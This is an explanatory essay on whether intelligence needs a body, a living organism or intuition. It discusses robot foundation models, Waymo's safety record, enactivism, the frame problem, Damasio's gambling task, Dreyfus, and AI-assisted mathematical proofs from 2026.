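1. Software turns the camera images and the instruction ("put the cup in the sink") into lists of numbers, as it does for an LLM, and usually adds the current position of the robot's joints.
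2. A network that has already trained on text and images from the internet processes them together.
3. The network outputs commands for the arm and gripper.
4. The motors carry out some of the commands, the cameras take new pictures, and the loop starts again.

Google DeepMind's RT-2, from 2023, divided the range of each movement into 256 steps and predicted a step number the way an LLM predicts a token. If the gripper can move up to 10 centimetres either way, each step is about 0.8 millimetres. But predicting one number at a time is slow and makes the motion jerky.

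Later models such as π0, by the company Physical Intelligence, produce a whole stretch of movement at once. Let A be a list of the next 50 commands, covering about a second. The model starts with random numbers for A and then repeats

A ← A + 0.1 · v(A, images, instruction, joint positions)

ten times. The function v is what the network has learned. During training, developers mixed real movements with random noise, and the network learned which direction leads from the mixture back towards the real movement. After ten small steps in that direction, the random numbers have become a smooth reach for the cup.

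The internet training helped the robot. On objects, backgrounds and rooms it hadn't encountered, RT-2 succeeded 62% of the time, compared with 32% for RT-1, which lacked that training. When someone asked it to pick up the extinct animal, it chose a toy dinosaur. No one had shown it a robot arm picking up anything "extinct", so it must have connected a word from the internet with an object on the table. This counts against the view that symbols learned from text and pictures have no connection to the world. The training also reversed the order that Brooks recommended, because the network learned from text and pictures before it learned to control a robot.

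Unfamiliar homes are a harder test. In April 2025 Physical Intelligence had a robot running π0.5 put dishes in the sink, clear clothes off the floor and make beds in houses that weren't in its training data. The training included about 400 hours of a mobile robot working in roughly 100 other homes. The more homes it had trained in, the better it did in new ones, and with about 100 it came close to a version trained in the test home itself. It still made mistakes, such as getting stuck on an unfamiliar drawer handle.

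A year later, the company's π0.7 did some tasks that barely appeared in its training data. Asked to cook a sweet potato in an air fryer, it made a passable attempt, and it succeeded when a person talked it through the steps. The researchers could find only two relevant recordings in its data, neither showing the whole task. The model also folded shirts with a type of robot that had never folded any in its training data, about as well as experienced human operators did when they first tried to control that robot.

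These results are meaningful because people often learn from spoken explanations, but the company chose which demonstrations to show. In a public competition in December 2025, entrants attempted 50 long household chores in a simulator, and the winner scored 26%, including credit for partly finished chores. A ten-year-old could do most of them without instruction. Successive models have improved, so it is hard to argue for a fixed limit, but the gap between machines and people in ordinary housework was still wide.

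### Waymo's safety record and the closed freeway

Driverless cars have the longest public record of any robots. They have bodies in Brooks's sense, with cameras, lasers and radar for perception and a two-tonne machine to control. Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans...* (November 2026) reports Waymo's analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026, in which its cars were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers.

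In the same month, California barred those cars from its freeways. Several had driven into a stretch closed for construction, and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars holding back traffic. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries. It paused driverless freeway rides nationwide, for the second time in 2026, but continued to provide more than half a million rides a week on city streets.

These facts are compatible because the crash figure is an average over an enormous number of mostly ordinary miles, on which a driver that never gets tired, drunk or distracted has a large advantage. A closed freeway makes up a tiny share of those miles, and because nobody was hurt, the incident wouldn't have counted as an injury crash. An excellent safety record of this kind can therefore be weak evidence of how the car copes with rare situations, like the lines of snow that Poth imagined on a motorway.

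The failure also doesn't look like the kind that embodied cognition would predict. The cars steered, braked and kept their distance well enough to avoid hitting anybody, but at least one misinterpreted the purpose of the patrol cars. A human driver sees that the police are blocking the road deliberately and that going round them would defeat the purpose. People learn this from living among other people, and most would know it before their first driving lesson. More practice at controlling a vehicle wouldn't necessarily teach it, while an LLM that has never driven can explain it.

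That makes a permanent limit unlikely in this case, because engineers can add examples of closures to the training data or give the car a model that encodes what a police roadblock is for. It is less certain that they can do so reliably. Carscoops' *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (November 2026) reports that the company had no fix yet for one of its two recalls, and situations that nobody thought to include will keep arising on the road.

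## Whether intelligence requires a living organism

Some theorists think only a living organism can have goals of its own or work out what matters in a new situation. On this view, adding cameras and arms to a computer will never be enough to make it intelligent. This is a stronger claim than embodied cognition, because a machine such as a driverless car can have a body without being alive. If the theorists are right, the difference between people and machines is radical in Adler's sense, and bacteria are on the same side of it as people.

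### Systems that make themselves

In the early 1970s the Chilean biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela coined the word "autopoiesis", from the Greek for self-production, to describe what living things have in common. An autopoietic system keeps making its own parts, and those parts form the network that does the making. It also maintains a boundary between itself and its surroundings. In a cell, for example, enzymes build the membrane, the membrane keeps the enzymes together, and the cell replaces both as they wear out. A car factory is not autopoietic, because it makes cars rather than its own parts. A robot vacuum cleaner that recharges itself comes a little closer, but it cannot make its own replacement battery.

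Varela, Evan Thompson and Eleanor Rosch developed a theory of mind called enactivism in *The Embodied Mind* (1991), and Thompson later tied it closely to life. One of his examples is a bacterium swimming towards sugar. Sugar is food only for an organism that needs it to survive, not because of anything in its chemistry. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) similarly contrasts a thirsty animal, which travels a long way to find water, with a river in a drought, which does nothing to refill itself.

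Enactivists connect having needs with thinking because any two things are alike in countless ways. According to *Toward Enactive Artificial Intelligence* (2026), an agent's goals and needs determine which of those similarities count. On this view, without needs, no similarity would matter more than any other.

It isn't obvious that something must be able to die to care about anything. In myth, the Greek gods were immortal but still wanted many things. Autopoiesis also doesn't explain degrees of good and bad, since a cell either keeps making itself or dies. Ezequiel Di Paolo pointed this out in 2005. He added that an organism must also detect when it is heading for trouble and change course, an ability engineers know how to build into machines.

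### The frame problem

The claim that machines can't tell what matters draws on a difficulty that John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes ran into in 1969, when they were trying to write logic for robots that plan. Suppose a robot knows that a red cup is on the table and that the lamp is on, and has a rule that moving the cup to the shelf puts the cup on the shelf. After the move, it can't deduce that the cup is still red or the lamp still on, because the rule covers only what changes. A programmer could add a statement for each fact that each action leaves unchanged, but 50 actions and 200 facts might need 10,000 statements.

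Logicians found a way round this by letting the robot assume that a fact stays true unless a rule gives a reason for it to change. Making this work in awkward cases took decades, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem* describes the technical problem as more or less solved.

Philosophers had meanwhile found a broader problem behind it. Dennett's *Cognitive Wheels* describes a robot whose spare battery is on a wagon in a room with a time bomb. The robot pulls the wagon out, but the bomb is on the wagon too. As Conscious Entities' *Global workspace beats frame problem* (2010) recounts, the designers' next robot tries to deduce everything that would follow from moving the wagon, and the bomb goes off before it finishes. They then build a robot that is meant to ignore irrelevant consequences, but its bomb explodes while it is still identifying all the consequences it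 should ignore.

The last robot fails because it has to examine each fact to dismiss it. People somehow think of the bomb without ever considering the colour of the walls. Wheeler (2008), in *Cognition in Context*, defines the frame problem as the difficulty of explaining, without appealing to magic, how anything can be sensitive to what is relevant in context.

Murray Shanahan and Bernard Baars proposed that many specialised processes work at the same time, each responding to a particular kind of input, and compete to send their results to all the others. A process that recognises bombs could then alert the others without any process having to check irrelevant details such as the walls.

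### The argument that relevance can't be computed

Jaeger, Riedl and colleagues (2024), in *Naturalizing relevance realization*, think that no program could do the whole job. One of them, John Vervaeke, had earlier helped to develop the idea of relevance realization, meaning the process of picking out what matters. They distinguish small worlds such as chess, in which someone has laid out all the possibilities in advance, from the large world that organisms live in. Their argument is roughly this:

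1. In a large world, an indefinite number of things might matter, and few problems are well defined.
2. Before anyone can solve a problem by following rules, something has to settle which features matter and what would count as a solution.
3. An algorithm works only inside a frame of symbols, operations and targets that it already has.
4. Another algorithm could choose the frame, but it would need a frame of its own, and so on without end.
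5. So no algorithm can fully capture relevance realization.
6. Organisms realize relevance all the time. They have goals of their own, above all staying alive, and whatever helps or hinders those goals is relevant to them.
7. So thinking in organisms is not, at bottom, computation.

The bacterium *E. coli* is a problem for step 4. It swims straight for about a second, then tumbles and sets off in a random direction. If food has been increasing over the last few seconds, it tumbles less often, so on average it drifts towards the food. A programmer could write that rule in a few lines. Jaeger and colleagues count this behaviour as basic relevance realization and explain it by trial and error over many generations. So the bacterium's regress ends in a mechanism that nobody had to choose by reasoning. A machine's regress could end in the same way, with weights that training produced by trial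 and error.

Jaeger and colleagues accept that a program can mimic relevance realization, but say it will always leave something out, partly because evolution keeps opening up possibilities that nobody could list beforehand. That may be true, but a claim about what bacteria might become over millions of years doesn't show that a program will fail to detect the sugar today.

Step 3 also conflates having a fixed set of symbols with having a fixed set of features of a situation that the system can treat as important. An LLM does have a fixed set of tokens, but English has only 26 letters, and this doesn't limit what a novelist can write about.

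For mathematical support, they cite Gödel's theorem, as an analogy, and a conjecture by the biologist Robert Rosen, who argued that no computable model can completely capture a system whose working parts all produce one another. But in 2009 Matteo Mossio, Giuseppe Longo and John Stewart expressed this circular organisation in the lambda calculus, a notation for computable functions. If their result is correct, circularity alone doesn't make life uncomputable.

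### Agents in unfamiliar settings

Researchers can test the argument on current systems, though some tests are better than others. *Evaluating Large Language Models on the Frame and Symbol Grounding Problems* (2025) turns the frame problem into written questions for LLMs. A good answer is weak evidence, because philosophers have written about Dennett's robots for forty years, and a model may have learned the answer from their work.

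The ARC-AGI-3 games are a better test, because GPT-6 Astra had to find out for itself which shapes and keys mattered, and succeeded. Programming agents face a more ordinary version of this problem whenever they look for a bug in a large program. They open a few promising files without first proving that the thousands of others are irrelevant.

LLMs avoid the failure of Dennett's last robot partly because of how transformers work. In a standard transformer, each layer scores every earlier token for its relevance to the current one, then draws mostly on those with high scores. The network learned how to score tokens in training, and it calculates the scores all at once instead of reasoning through the tokens one by one. If the text mentions a bomb on the wagon, "bomb" can strongly affect the plan while the walls hardly affect it.

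This doesn't always work. The Waymo car that tried to get around the patrol cars had detected them but missed the relevant fact about them. People miss relevant facts too, which is why surgeons use checklists. Dennett's problem was to explain how anything could be good at finding the relevant facts without examining everything, and machines that are often good at it are a partial answer.

One reply, from Jaeger and colleagues, is that a machine that seems to anticipate events is always serving a target that is "ultimately predefined and externally imposed". That is true of the ARC-AGI-3 games. But the regress argument was meant to show that no algorithm can find out what is relevant, regardless of who supplied the goal. If an agent can find this out once it has a goal, the remaining claim is that machines have no goals of their own.

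### Where goals come from

A bacterium doesn't choose its goals any more than a machine does, since natural selection made it seek sugar. *A Matter of Time* (2026) explains why enactivists still see a difference. A designer specifies a machine's target in advance, whereas an organism's most basic goal, to keep existing as a working whole, comes from its own organisation. A chess program would run just as well if an engineer gave it the goal of losing, but a bacterium that stopped seeking food would soon die.

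This is a real difference, but much of human intelligence has little to do with survival. A mathematician can see which lemma matters to a proof that has no practical use. People also take goals from employers and teachers, and an accountant can tell which receipts are relevant even though someone else wanted the accounts done. Human curiosity probably grew out of the needs of animals, but that doesn't show that every intelligent system must get its interests in the same way.

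Opinions about today's agents differ accordingly. *On the Creativity of AI Agents* (2026) finds that they aren't intrinsically motivated and work only on external inputs. *Noosemia* (2025) says, in the enactivists' terms, that LLM agents are to some extent "enacting a world of relevance" by acting in a digital environment and responding to the results. Both could be right, because an agent can discover what matters for a task it has no interest in.

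Engineers can also build machines that could perish, even though the machines aren't alive. *Synthetic Linguistic Agency* (2026) describes an embodied "mortal" agent that must have a body, take part in conversations, and be precarious, meaning that its continuation depends on what happens to it. Some earlier artificial agents had a body and were precarious but lacked language, while persistent personal assistants have language but no body or precariousness. Jaeger and colleagues would probably answer that this danger comes from the designers too, because the agent doesn't make its own parts. In that case their objection is about self-manufacture rather than mortality, and they need to explain why self-manufacture should matter for intelligence.

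### Damasio's card game

The neurologist Antonio Damasio offers evidence that thinking depends on a living body. He studied patients with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region above the eyes. Many had normal intelligence scores but made ruinous decisions. Damasio offered one patient two dates for his next appointment, and the man, rather like Dennett's second robot, spent almost half an hour listing reasons for and against each, including the likely weather. When Damasio finally suggested one of the dates, the patient agreed at once.

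According to Damasio's somatic marker hypothesis, the body learns from experience to react to options that turned out badly, for instance by tightening the stomach. These reactions rule out most options before reasoning starts. In 1994 Antoine Bechara, Damasio and colleagues introduced the Iowa gambling task to study this. Players take 100 cards, one at a time, from any of four decks.

| Deck | Win on every card | Losses in ten cards | Result after ten cards |
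|---|---|---|---|
| A | $100 | Five, adding up to $1,250 | −$250 |
| B | $100 | One of $1,250 | −$250 |
| C | $50 | Five, adding up to $250 | +$250 |
| D | $50 | One of $250 | +$250 |

Healthy players usually start with A and B, then move to C and D. The patients kept returning to A and B.

In 1997 the researchers measured how much the players sweated. After about ten cards, the ten healthy players began to sweat slightly before reaching for a bad deck, although they couldn't yet say anything was wrong with it. By card 80, seven could explain which decks were bad, and the other three chose well anyway. None of the six patients sweated in anticipation. Three of them worked out which decks were bad but kept choosing from them.

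Later experiments weakened the case that bodily feelings were guiding the healthy players:

- In 2004 Tiago Maia and James McClelland asked players more detailed questions as they went along. Players who chose well could nearly always report which decks were better, so they may not have needed an unconscious signal.
- In 2005 Lesley Fellows and Martha Farah rearranged the cards so that the bad decks no longer began with a run of wins. Patients with the same kind of damage then did as well as healthy people. Their trouble may therefore have been in abandoning a choice that had once paid off.
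- People with spinal injuries, and people whose nerves no longer regulate sweating and heart rate properly, also did about as well as others, although their brains receive less information from the body.

Damasio could answer the last objection, since he had always accepted that the brain can simulate a bodily reaction without producing one. But if a simulated reaction is enough, the hypothesis no longer requires a real one at the moment of choice.

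A simple program can learn the game without any body. It keeps one number, V, for each deck, starting at zero, and after each card changes it by

V ← V + 0.1 · (result − V).

A $100 win from deck B raises that deck's value to 10. If the next card from B brings a $100 win and the $1,250 loss, the value falls to −106. The program mostly picks the deck with the highest value, but sometimes tries another in case that deck's low value came from bad luck. It will probably pick A and B more often at first, as people do.

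The task requires a signal of value that affects choices. The patients had living bodies, so having one wasn't sufficient, and the program shows that it isn't necessary for this game. But the game states its values in dollars. When someone is choosing a career, nobody supplies the numbers, and bodily feelings may provide much of a person's sense of what each option is worth. *Interoceptive machine framework* (2026) proposes giving machines a counterpart to these feelings, in the form of internal variables that the machine has to regulate and that help determine what is relevant to it. Whether such variables could provide a value for a career, as V does for a deck of cards, is an open question, but they don't have to describe living tissue.

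### Seth on life and consciousness

Anil Seth makes a more careful case for the importance of life, though it is mainly about consciousness. His fullest account, *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*, first argues against the assumption that running the right computation would be enough to produce experience. Computers keep software separate from hardware, so the same program can run on different machines, but brains have no such clean division. For example, some of the electrical spikes that neurons send may also protect the cells from damaging chemicals. Nitric oxide, which carries signals in the brain, passes straight through cell membranes, so a silicon copy of the brain would have to detect it at an enormous number of places.

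Seth's positive argument starts from the theory that perception is the brain's best guess about what is causing its sensory signals. The brain also guesses about the inside of the body, mainly to keep things such as blood pressure within safe limits. Seth thinks we experience this regulation as emotion and mood, which is why feelings are good or bad. This self-maintenance extends down to single cells, which constantly rebuild themselves. He finds no level at which the biology stops and a separate program begins, and concludes that consciousness probably depends on life.

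The last step is the weakest. Human feelings are plausibly the way they are because they help to regulate a living body, but it doesn't follow that nothing else could feel. Feathers keep birds warm and help them fly, yet aeroplanes fly without feathers. Seth admits that his case "may well be wrong", and he doesn't claim that all living things are conscious or that life has to be made of carbon.

Very little of this carries over to intelligence. Seth uses Legg and Hutter's definition, which defines intelligence by what a system does. A simulated storm makes nothing wet, but a computer that simulates a chess player well enough does play chess. In his prize-winning essay of January 2026, Seth wrote that today's AI systems are arguably already intelligent in some ways. His article leaves open the possibility that some kinds of intelligence depend on biological details that no computer could simulate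 accurately enough. Supporting that idea would take an example of something that people can do and machines keep failing at because they can't simulate those details.

### The functionalist reply

Functionalists hold that a mind depends on how a system is organised, not on what it is made of. In a well-known thought experiment that supports this view, surgeons replace your neurons one at a time with silicon parts that respond to every input exactly as the neurons did, until none of the originals are left. Your behaviour stays the same throughout, and it seems strange to suppose that your experience faded away while you went on talking about it.

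Seth reports two objections to the thought experiment. The philosopher Ned Block replies that it is circular, because if experience does depend on living cells, it would fade. Others doubt that any silicon part could copy everything a neuron does, including its chemistry.

Block's objection doesn't apply to intelligence as Legg and Hutter define it. By assumption, the person with the silicon brain behaves as before and so achieves the same goals. The doubt about perfect copies is still relevant, but an intelligent machine doesn't have to be a perfect copy of anyone's brain, as Simon argued about emulation.

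Another reply is that life and computation are not opposites. Gardels (2026), in *Only What Is Alive Can Be Conscious*, contrasts Seth with Blaise Agüera y Arcas and James Manyika of Google, who argue that "life is inherently computational". In the 1940s John von Neumann worked out how a machine could build a copy of itself by following a stored description and then copying the description too, which is roughly what cells do with DNA. This shows that reproduction has a computational side. But a cell also has to find molecules and energy, while a program runs on electricity supplied from outside.

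### Several intelligences

The philosopher Paul Dumouchel argues in *Intelligence, Artificial and Otherwise* (2019) that "intelligence" refers to one loose group of abilities in people and another in machines. In his view, no single scale measures both, so it only makes sense to compare particular abilities. He thus avoids asking whether machines have the same intelligence as organisms.

He still sees a general difference in how humans and machines exist in the world. A person is in one place at a time and has to live with the results of acting there. Most AI systems are what he calls analytical agents, pieces of software within a larger arrangement of computers, companies and people. Such an agent has no meaningful location and no needs of its own. A tiger adapts to the jungle in order to survive, while a robotic lawnmower adapts to the garden in order to mow, because its designer defined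 adapting that way.

Dumouchel concluded from this that artificial systems could only ever repeat one point of view, but an LLM can argue several sides of a case. His worry makes more sense for decisions than for arguments. If one model screens a million job applications, it may make the same mistake about all of them, whereas a thousand human recruiters would disagree with one another.

He attributes machines' lack of needs to what people want from them, which is mostly obedience, and doesn't regard it as a fixed limit. The gap could therefore last a long time even without a biological cause, since few people would buy a lawnmower with goals of its own.

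## Intuition and expert judgement

Critics who accept that a machine could have a body, or even goals of its own, may still think it would lack intuition. Intuition is quick judgement made without reasons the judge can state. A nurse who senses that a patient is about to get worse has it, and so does an editor who knows by page two that a novel won't work. But people use the word for several abilities, and machines are much better at some than at others.

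### Four abilities called intuition

| Ability | Example in a person | What would show it in a machine |
|---|---|---|
| Recognising a learned pattern | A chess master sees a strong move at a glance | Strong moves without looking ahead |
| Skill that can't be put into words | Riding a bicycle | Skill that nobody wrote down as rules |
| Sudden insight | Seeing a problem in a way that makes it easy | A proof that depends on a new idea |
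| Judging what is worth pursuing | Choosing a research problem | Good choices about what to try next |

Herbert Simon, an economist and psychologist who helped to found AI, thought that intuition was "nothing more and nothing less than recognition". In 1973 he and William Chase showed people a chess position from a real game for five seconds and asked them to rebuild it. A master put about 16 pieces in the right place and a beginner about four. When the pieces were placed at random, the master did no better than the beginner. Years of play had taught him to recognise thousands of groups of pieces, each of which could bring a suitable move to mind, but his memory was no better in general.

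The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi was interested in skills that people can't explain. "We can know more than we can tell," he wrote in 1966. For example, a cyclist who starts to fall to the right turns the handlebars to the right. Polanyi worked out that, for a given tilt, the sharpness of the turn should be inversely proportional to the square of the speed, so at half the speed the cyclist has to turn four times as sharply. Hardly any cyclist knows this rule, and learning it wouldn't teach anyone to ride.

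Sudden insight is different again, because it may come to someone who has no experience of the problem. In one puzzle, people try to use 31 dominoes to cover the 62 squares left on a chessboard after two opposite corners are cut off. Most people try one arrangement after another, but it helps to think about colours. Every domino covers one black square and one white one, but opposite corners have the same colour, so 32 squares of one colour remain and only 30 of the other, and no arrangement can work. In 1990 Craig Kaplan and Simon found that people solved this sooner when the squares carried the words "bread" and "butter" in place of colours, since the words suggest pairs. They concluded that insight is also a kind of search, but through ways of describing the problem. If they were right, a machine that searched for its answer may still have had insight.

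Scientists often call the ability to judge what is worth pursuing "research taste". It is the hardest of these abilities to test, because a choice may take years to prove worthwhile and nobody sees what the alternatives would have produced.

### When to trust a hunch

The psychologist Gary Klein spent years admiring the intuition of experts, while Daniel Kahneman spent his documenting how badly intuition misleads people. In 2009 they published a joint article to find out where they disagreed, and found that they mostly didn't. They agreed that an expert's intuition deserves trust under two conditions:

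- The situation contains cues that reliably go with what happens next.
- The expert has had enough practice to learn those cues, with quick and clear feedback.

One of Klein's cases was a fire lieutenant whose crew was spraying water on a kitchen fire. The water had less effect than expected, the living room was too hot for such a small fire, and the house was strangely quiet. He ordered everyone out, and moments later the floor collapsed. The main fire was in the basement beneath them. The lieutenant attributed his decision to extrasensory perception, but Klein thought he had noticed that this fire did not match the many he had seen before.

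Stock pickers get plenty of practice too, but the cues are very weak, because a share's price already reflects what other investors know. Kahneman analysed the results of 25 investment advisers over eight years. If some had been more skilful than others, those who did well in one year should have tended to do well in others. The average correlation between one year's ranking and another's was 0.01. The advisers still felt like experts, and Kahneman and Klein warned that confidence is a poor guide to whether a hunch is sound.

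Neither condition mentions a brain, so we can apply both to neural networks.

| | Reliable cues? | Practice with quick feedback? | Trust the hunch? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firefighter | Yes, fires follow physical regularities | Yes, over a long career | Usually, in familiar kinds of building |
| Stock picker | Hardly any | Results are frequent but mostly luck | No |
| Network trained on chess | Yes | Billions of scored moves | Yes, in positions like those in training |
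| Network trained on share prices | Hardly any | Plenty of data, mostly luck | No |
| LLM choosing a research project | Some | Very little, and slow | Not without checking |

Neural networks get far more practice than human experts, since an LLM gets feedback on every token in its training text. But practice doesn't help when there are no reliable cues to learn, so a network picking shares is in the same position as a financial adviser. The network's confidence can be more useful than the adviser's, though. In 2023 OpenAI found that before the final stage of GPT-4's training, the model's confidence in its multiple-choice answers closely matched how often it was right. The final stage made the match worse.

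### The Dreyfus critique

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus began attacking AI in 1965, when nearly all of its programs followed explicit rules. He and his brother Stuart, an applied mathematician, later described how people acquire a skill in five stages. Their examples included driving:

1. A novice follows rules that need no experience, such as changing gear at a certain speed.
2. An advanced beginner also goes by things that only experience teaches, such as the sound of the engine.
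3. A competent driver has a plan, and works out whether to slow down for a bend from the speed, the road surface and the time available.
4. A proficient driver feels at once that the car is going too fast, then decides what to do about it.
5. An expert's foot comes off the accelerator without any decision.

In the 1970s and 1980s, programmers built "expert systems" by interviewing specialists and turning their answers into hundreds of if-then rules. The Dreyfus brothers argued that rules are for beginners, and that an expert who has to state one falls back on what he learned as a student, so the program ends up with a student's knowledge. They predicted that such programs would never get past competence.

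This explains why many expert systems disappointed their builders, but competence was sometimes enough for good results. MYCIN used several hundred rules to choose antibiotics. In a 1979 trial, specialists judged 65% of its prescriptions acceptable, compared with 42.5% to 62.5% for five members of Stanford's medical faculty.

The argument against AI in general needs a further premise:

1. Experts act without following rules they could state.
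2. A computer can do only what programmers have stated as rules.
3. So a computer can't have expert skill.

The second premise is false for trained networks. Programmers write the rule for adjusting the weights, but nobody writes rules for recognising a cat, and an engineer who looks at the weights can't usually say how the network recognises one. A trained network therefore has something very like Polanyi's unspoken knowledge. Its calculations follow the rules of arithmetic, but a cyclist's brain also obeys the laws of physics, and the Dreyfuses never thought this meant that cyclists ride by following rules.

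In a 1988 article, Hubert and Stuart Dreyfus accepted that neural networks escaped their old objection, but they raised another. Any set of examples fits many patterns, and a network may pick up one that no person would. Hubert liked to tell a story, which may never have happened, about an army network trained to spot tanks in photographs. It had instead learned to tell cloudy days from sunny ones, because the photographs with tanks were taken on a cloudy day. The brothers thought that a network would generalise as we do only if it had needs, emotions and a body like ours.

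Networks still pick up unintended patterns, as that objection warned, but its prediction has held up less well. LLMs generalise sensibly across a huge range of subjects without having bodies or physical needs. They probably get much of our sense of which things are alike from our writing.

### Chess and Go without calculation

An experiment by the Dreyfuses suggests that strong chess players don't need to calculate much. They asked Julio Kaplan, an international master, to add up numbers heard at about one a second while he played at five seconds a move against a slightly weaker master. The adding should have left him no attention for analysis, but he more than held his own.

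Chess programs had always relied on calculating ahead, so it was long fair to say that they won without intuition. In 2024 Anian Ruoss and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained one that did not calculate ahead. They used Stockfish, a program that searches through possible continuations, to score the legal moves in positions from 10 million games, which produced about 15 billion examples. They then trained a transformer with 270 million weights to predict the scores. It scored each legal move and played the best one, without considering the opponent's replies.

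The network reached a grandmaster-level rating of 2,895 in fast games against people on the website Lichess, but only 2,299 against other programs. It also failed to make steady progress in positions where every move won, so the researchers let Stockfish help it finish those games. The network was trained on scores that Stockfish had calculated, so one could call it a compressed search. But a master's intuition also comes from thousands of hours of analysis. In both cases, slow calculation during training made fast recognition possible later.

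Go shows how much recognition can do alone and how much search adds. AlphaGo Zero had a rating of 5,185 when it looked ahead and 3,055 when it played its network's first choice. The rating formula gives the weaker player an expected score of

1 / (1 + 10^(2130/400)),

or about one win in 200,000 games. Yet 3,055 was close to the strength of the earlier AlphaGo that had beaten the European champion 5–0. An intuitive network could play at a professional's level, but was hopeless against the same network with time to think.

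The network's judgements could also fail badly in unfamiliar positions. In 2023 Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur, beat one of the best Go programs in 14 games out of 15. He slowly built a ring of stones around one of the program's groups while playing distracting moves elsewhere. Researchers had found this tactic by training another program to look for weaknesses. A person would have noticed the ring forming. The program had played millions of games, but apparently very few like these, and looking ahead didn't help because it used the same network to judge future positions. This fits Kahneman and Klein's account, and the Dreyfuses' worry about how networks generalise.

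People can sometimes learn a skill from a neural network without having it explained in words. In 2023 Lisa Schut and colleagues searched the internal numbers of AlphaZero, a program that had taught itself chess, for patterns that it used but human players apparently didn't. They kept only the patterns that a second network could learn from examples. Four leading grandmasters tried some positions that involved these patterns, studied AlphaZero's play in others, and then tried new ones. All four found AlphaZero's moves more often in the last set than in the first. The study had only four players, and some of the gain may have come from warming up, but it seems that a person can learn an unspoken skill from a machine much as an apprentice learns one from a master.

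### Insight and the proofs of 2026

The mathematician Henri Poincaré left a famous description of insight. He was stepping onto a bus, thinking about something else, when he realised that the transformations he had been using to study a new type of function were identical to those of non-Euclidean geometry. A machine may have no such moment, and we couldn't easily tell if it did. But we can examine what it produces, and see whether a proof depends on a new idea or only on a great deal of checking. (Roger Penrose's claim that mathematical insight is beyond computers rested on Gödel's theorem, and failed for other reasons.)

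The proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture is a good test, because experts have worked through it. The computer scientists Scott Aaronson and Andris Ambainis wanted to know whether a quantum computer could answer yes-or-no questions about random strings of bits while reading exponentially fewer bits than an ordinary computer. They showed that it couldn't if a certain statement about polynomials was true. The statement concerns a bit's influence, which is the change in the polynomial's value when that bit flips, squared and averaged over all inputs. PSI's *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (2026) gives the example

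f(x) = 0.1 + 0.5x₄ + 0.2x₁x₂ + 0.1x₃,

where each x is 0 or 1. Flipping x₄ always changes f by 0.5, so its influence is 0.25. Flipping x₁ changes f by 0.2, but only when x₂ is 1, so its influence is 0.02. The conjecture was that if a polynomial has a low degree, stays between 0 and 1 and varies a good deal, some bit must have a substantial influence, however many bits there are. An ordinary computer can then read the influential bits and predict the quantum computer's answer.

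The startup Physical Superintelligence (PSI) ran its research system on an unreleased Anthropic model and had a complete proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture on the third day. The proof builds on earlier ideas by Shachar Lovett, Jiapeng Zhang, David Reimer and others. Four specialists who had proved a special case in August told PSI that the full proof brings several lines of work together "in a rather magical way". *Proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis Conjecture* (Blanc, Docter and colleagues, 2026) relates each of the four main steps to existing literature. Poincaré's insight similarly connected two things that mathematicians already knew.

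People contributed a great deal to this result. They posed the question, saw that it was really about polynomials, supplied the earlier ideas and built the system. David Turturean of PSI, whom Blanc and colleagues credit with the discovery, used the system to find the proof. The four specialists used Anthropic's public models to help them explain it. In *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)*, Aaronson (2026) wrote that he did not yet understand the proof. He thinks people would very likely have found one, given some more years.

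Experts reached a similar verdict on an October result about prime numbers. The Riemann hypothesis limits how far the number of primes up to x can stray from a smooth estimate, li(x). For x above 2,657, it implies an error smaller than

√x · ln x / 8π.

There are 78,498 primes up to a million, and the estimate is about 130 too high, well within the limit of 550. OpenAI's system first proved a weaker version, the quasi-Riemann hypothesis. Mathematicians had expected any proof to need new concepts. According to Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026), the system used none, but found hidden connections between old ones. The proof relied partly on techniques from Alexander Dunn, who called it "a surprising synthesis of well-known ideas".

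On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the full Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. It is 17.4 million lines of code for Lean, a program that checks every step. Nobody can say yet how much insight it contains. Alpöge's attempt at a readable version passed 250,000 pages, and *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* (Romero, 2026) quotes him calling it an "unreadable travesty of slop". *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) quotes the mathematician Kevin Buzzard: "we don't even know why the theorem is true". Alpöge also wrote that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line", which suggests that he did more in the earlier stages, but not how much. In *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, Aaronson (2026) expects that people will need years to extract the ideas.

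There may be a human proof to compare it with. Zhou (2026), in *The AI Era of Mathematics*, reports that Ravi Vakil, president of the American Mathematical Society, made a 940-page work public hours after the announcement, and a comment under Aaronson's post suggested that a person might have found a proof months earlier. If the human proof holds up, mathematicians can check whether the two proofs share their main ideas.

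### Search or new ideas

The polynomial Hirsch conjecture looks at first like a problem a machine could settle by trial and error, since one counterexample is enough to refute it. A polytope is a flat-sided shape in any number of dimensions, and its diameter is the largest number of edges needed to get from one corner to another by the shortest route. A cube has six faces and a diameter of 3. The conjecture was that the diameter never exceeds some fixed polynomial in the number of faces and dimensions. In *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False and Other Big News*, Kalai (2026) recalls Polymath3, an open online collaboration he ran in 2010, where mathematicians tried to prove or disprove the conjecture. OpenAI released a disproof on 24 November 2026.

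The model can't have found its counterexamples by building shapes and measuring them. Huiberts, in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!*, had not looked at the proof but passes on an AI's estimate that the smallest polytope it constructs has

10^(10^19)

dimensions. Just writing that number out would take ten billion billion digits. Whatever produced the construction had to reason about shapes far too large for any computer to store. It may still have tried many lines of reasoning first. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI's AI Disproves the Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture in a 57-Page Preprint*, notes that OpenAI hasn't disclosed what the model was asked, how much computing it used or how much people steered it.

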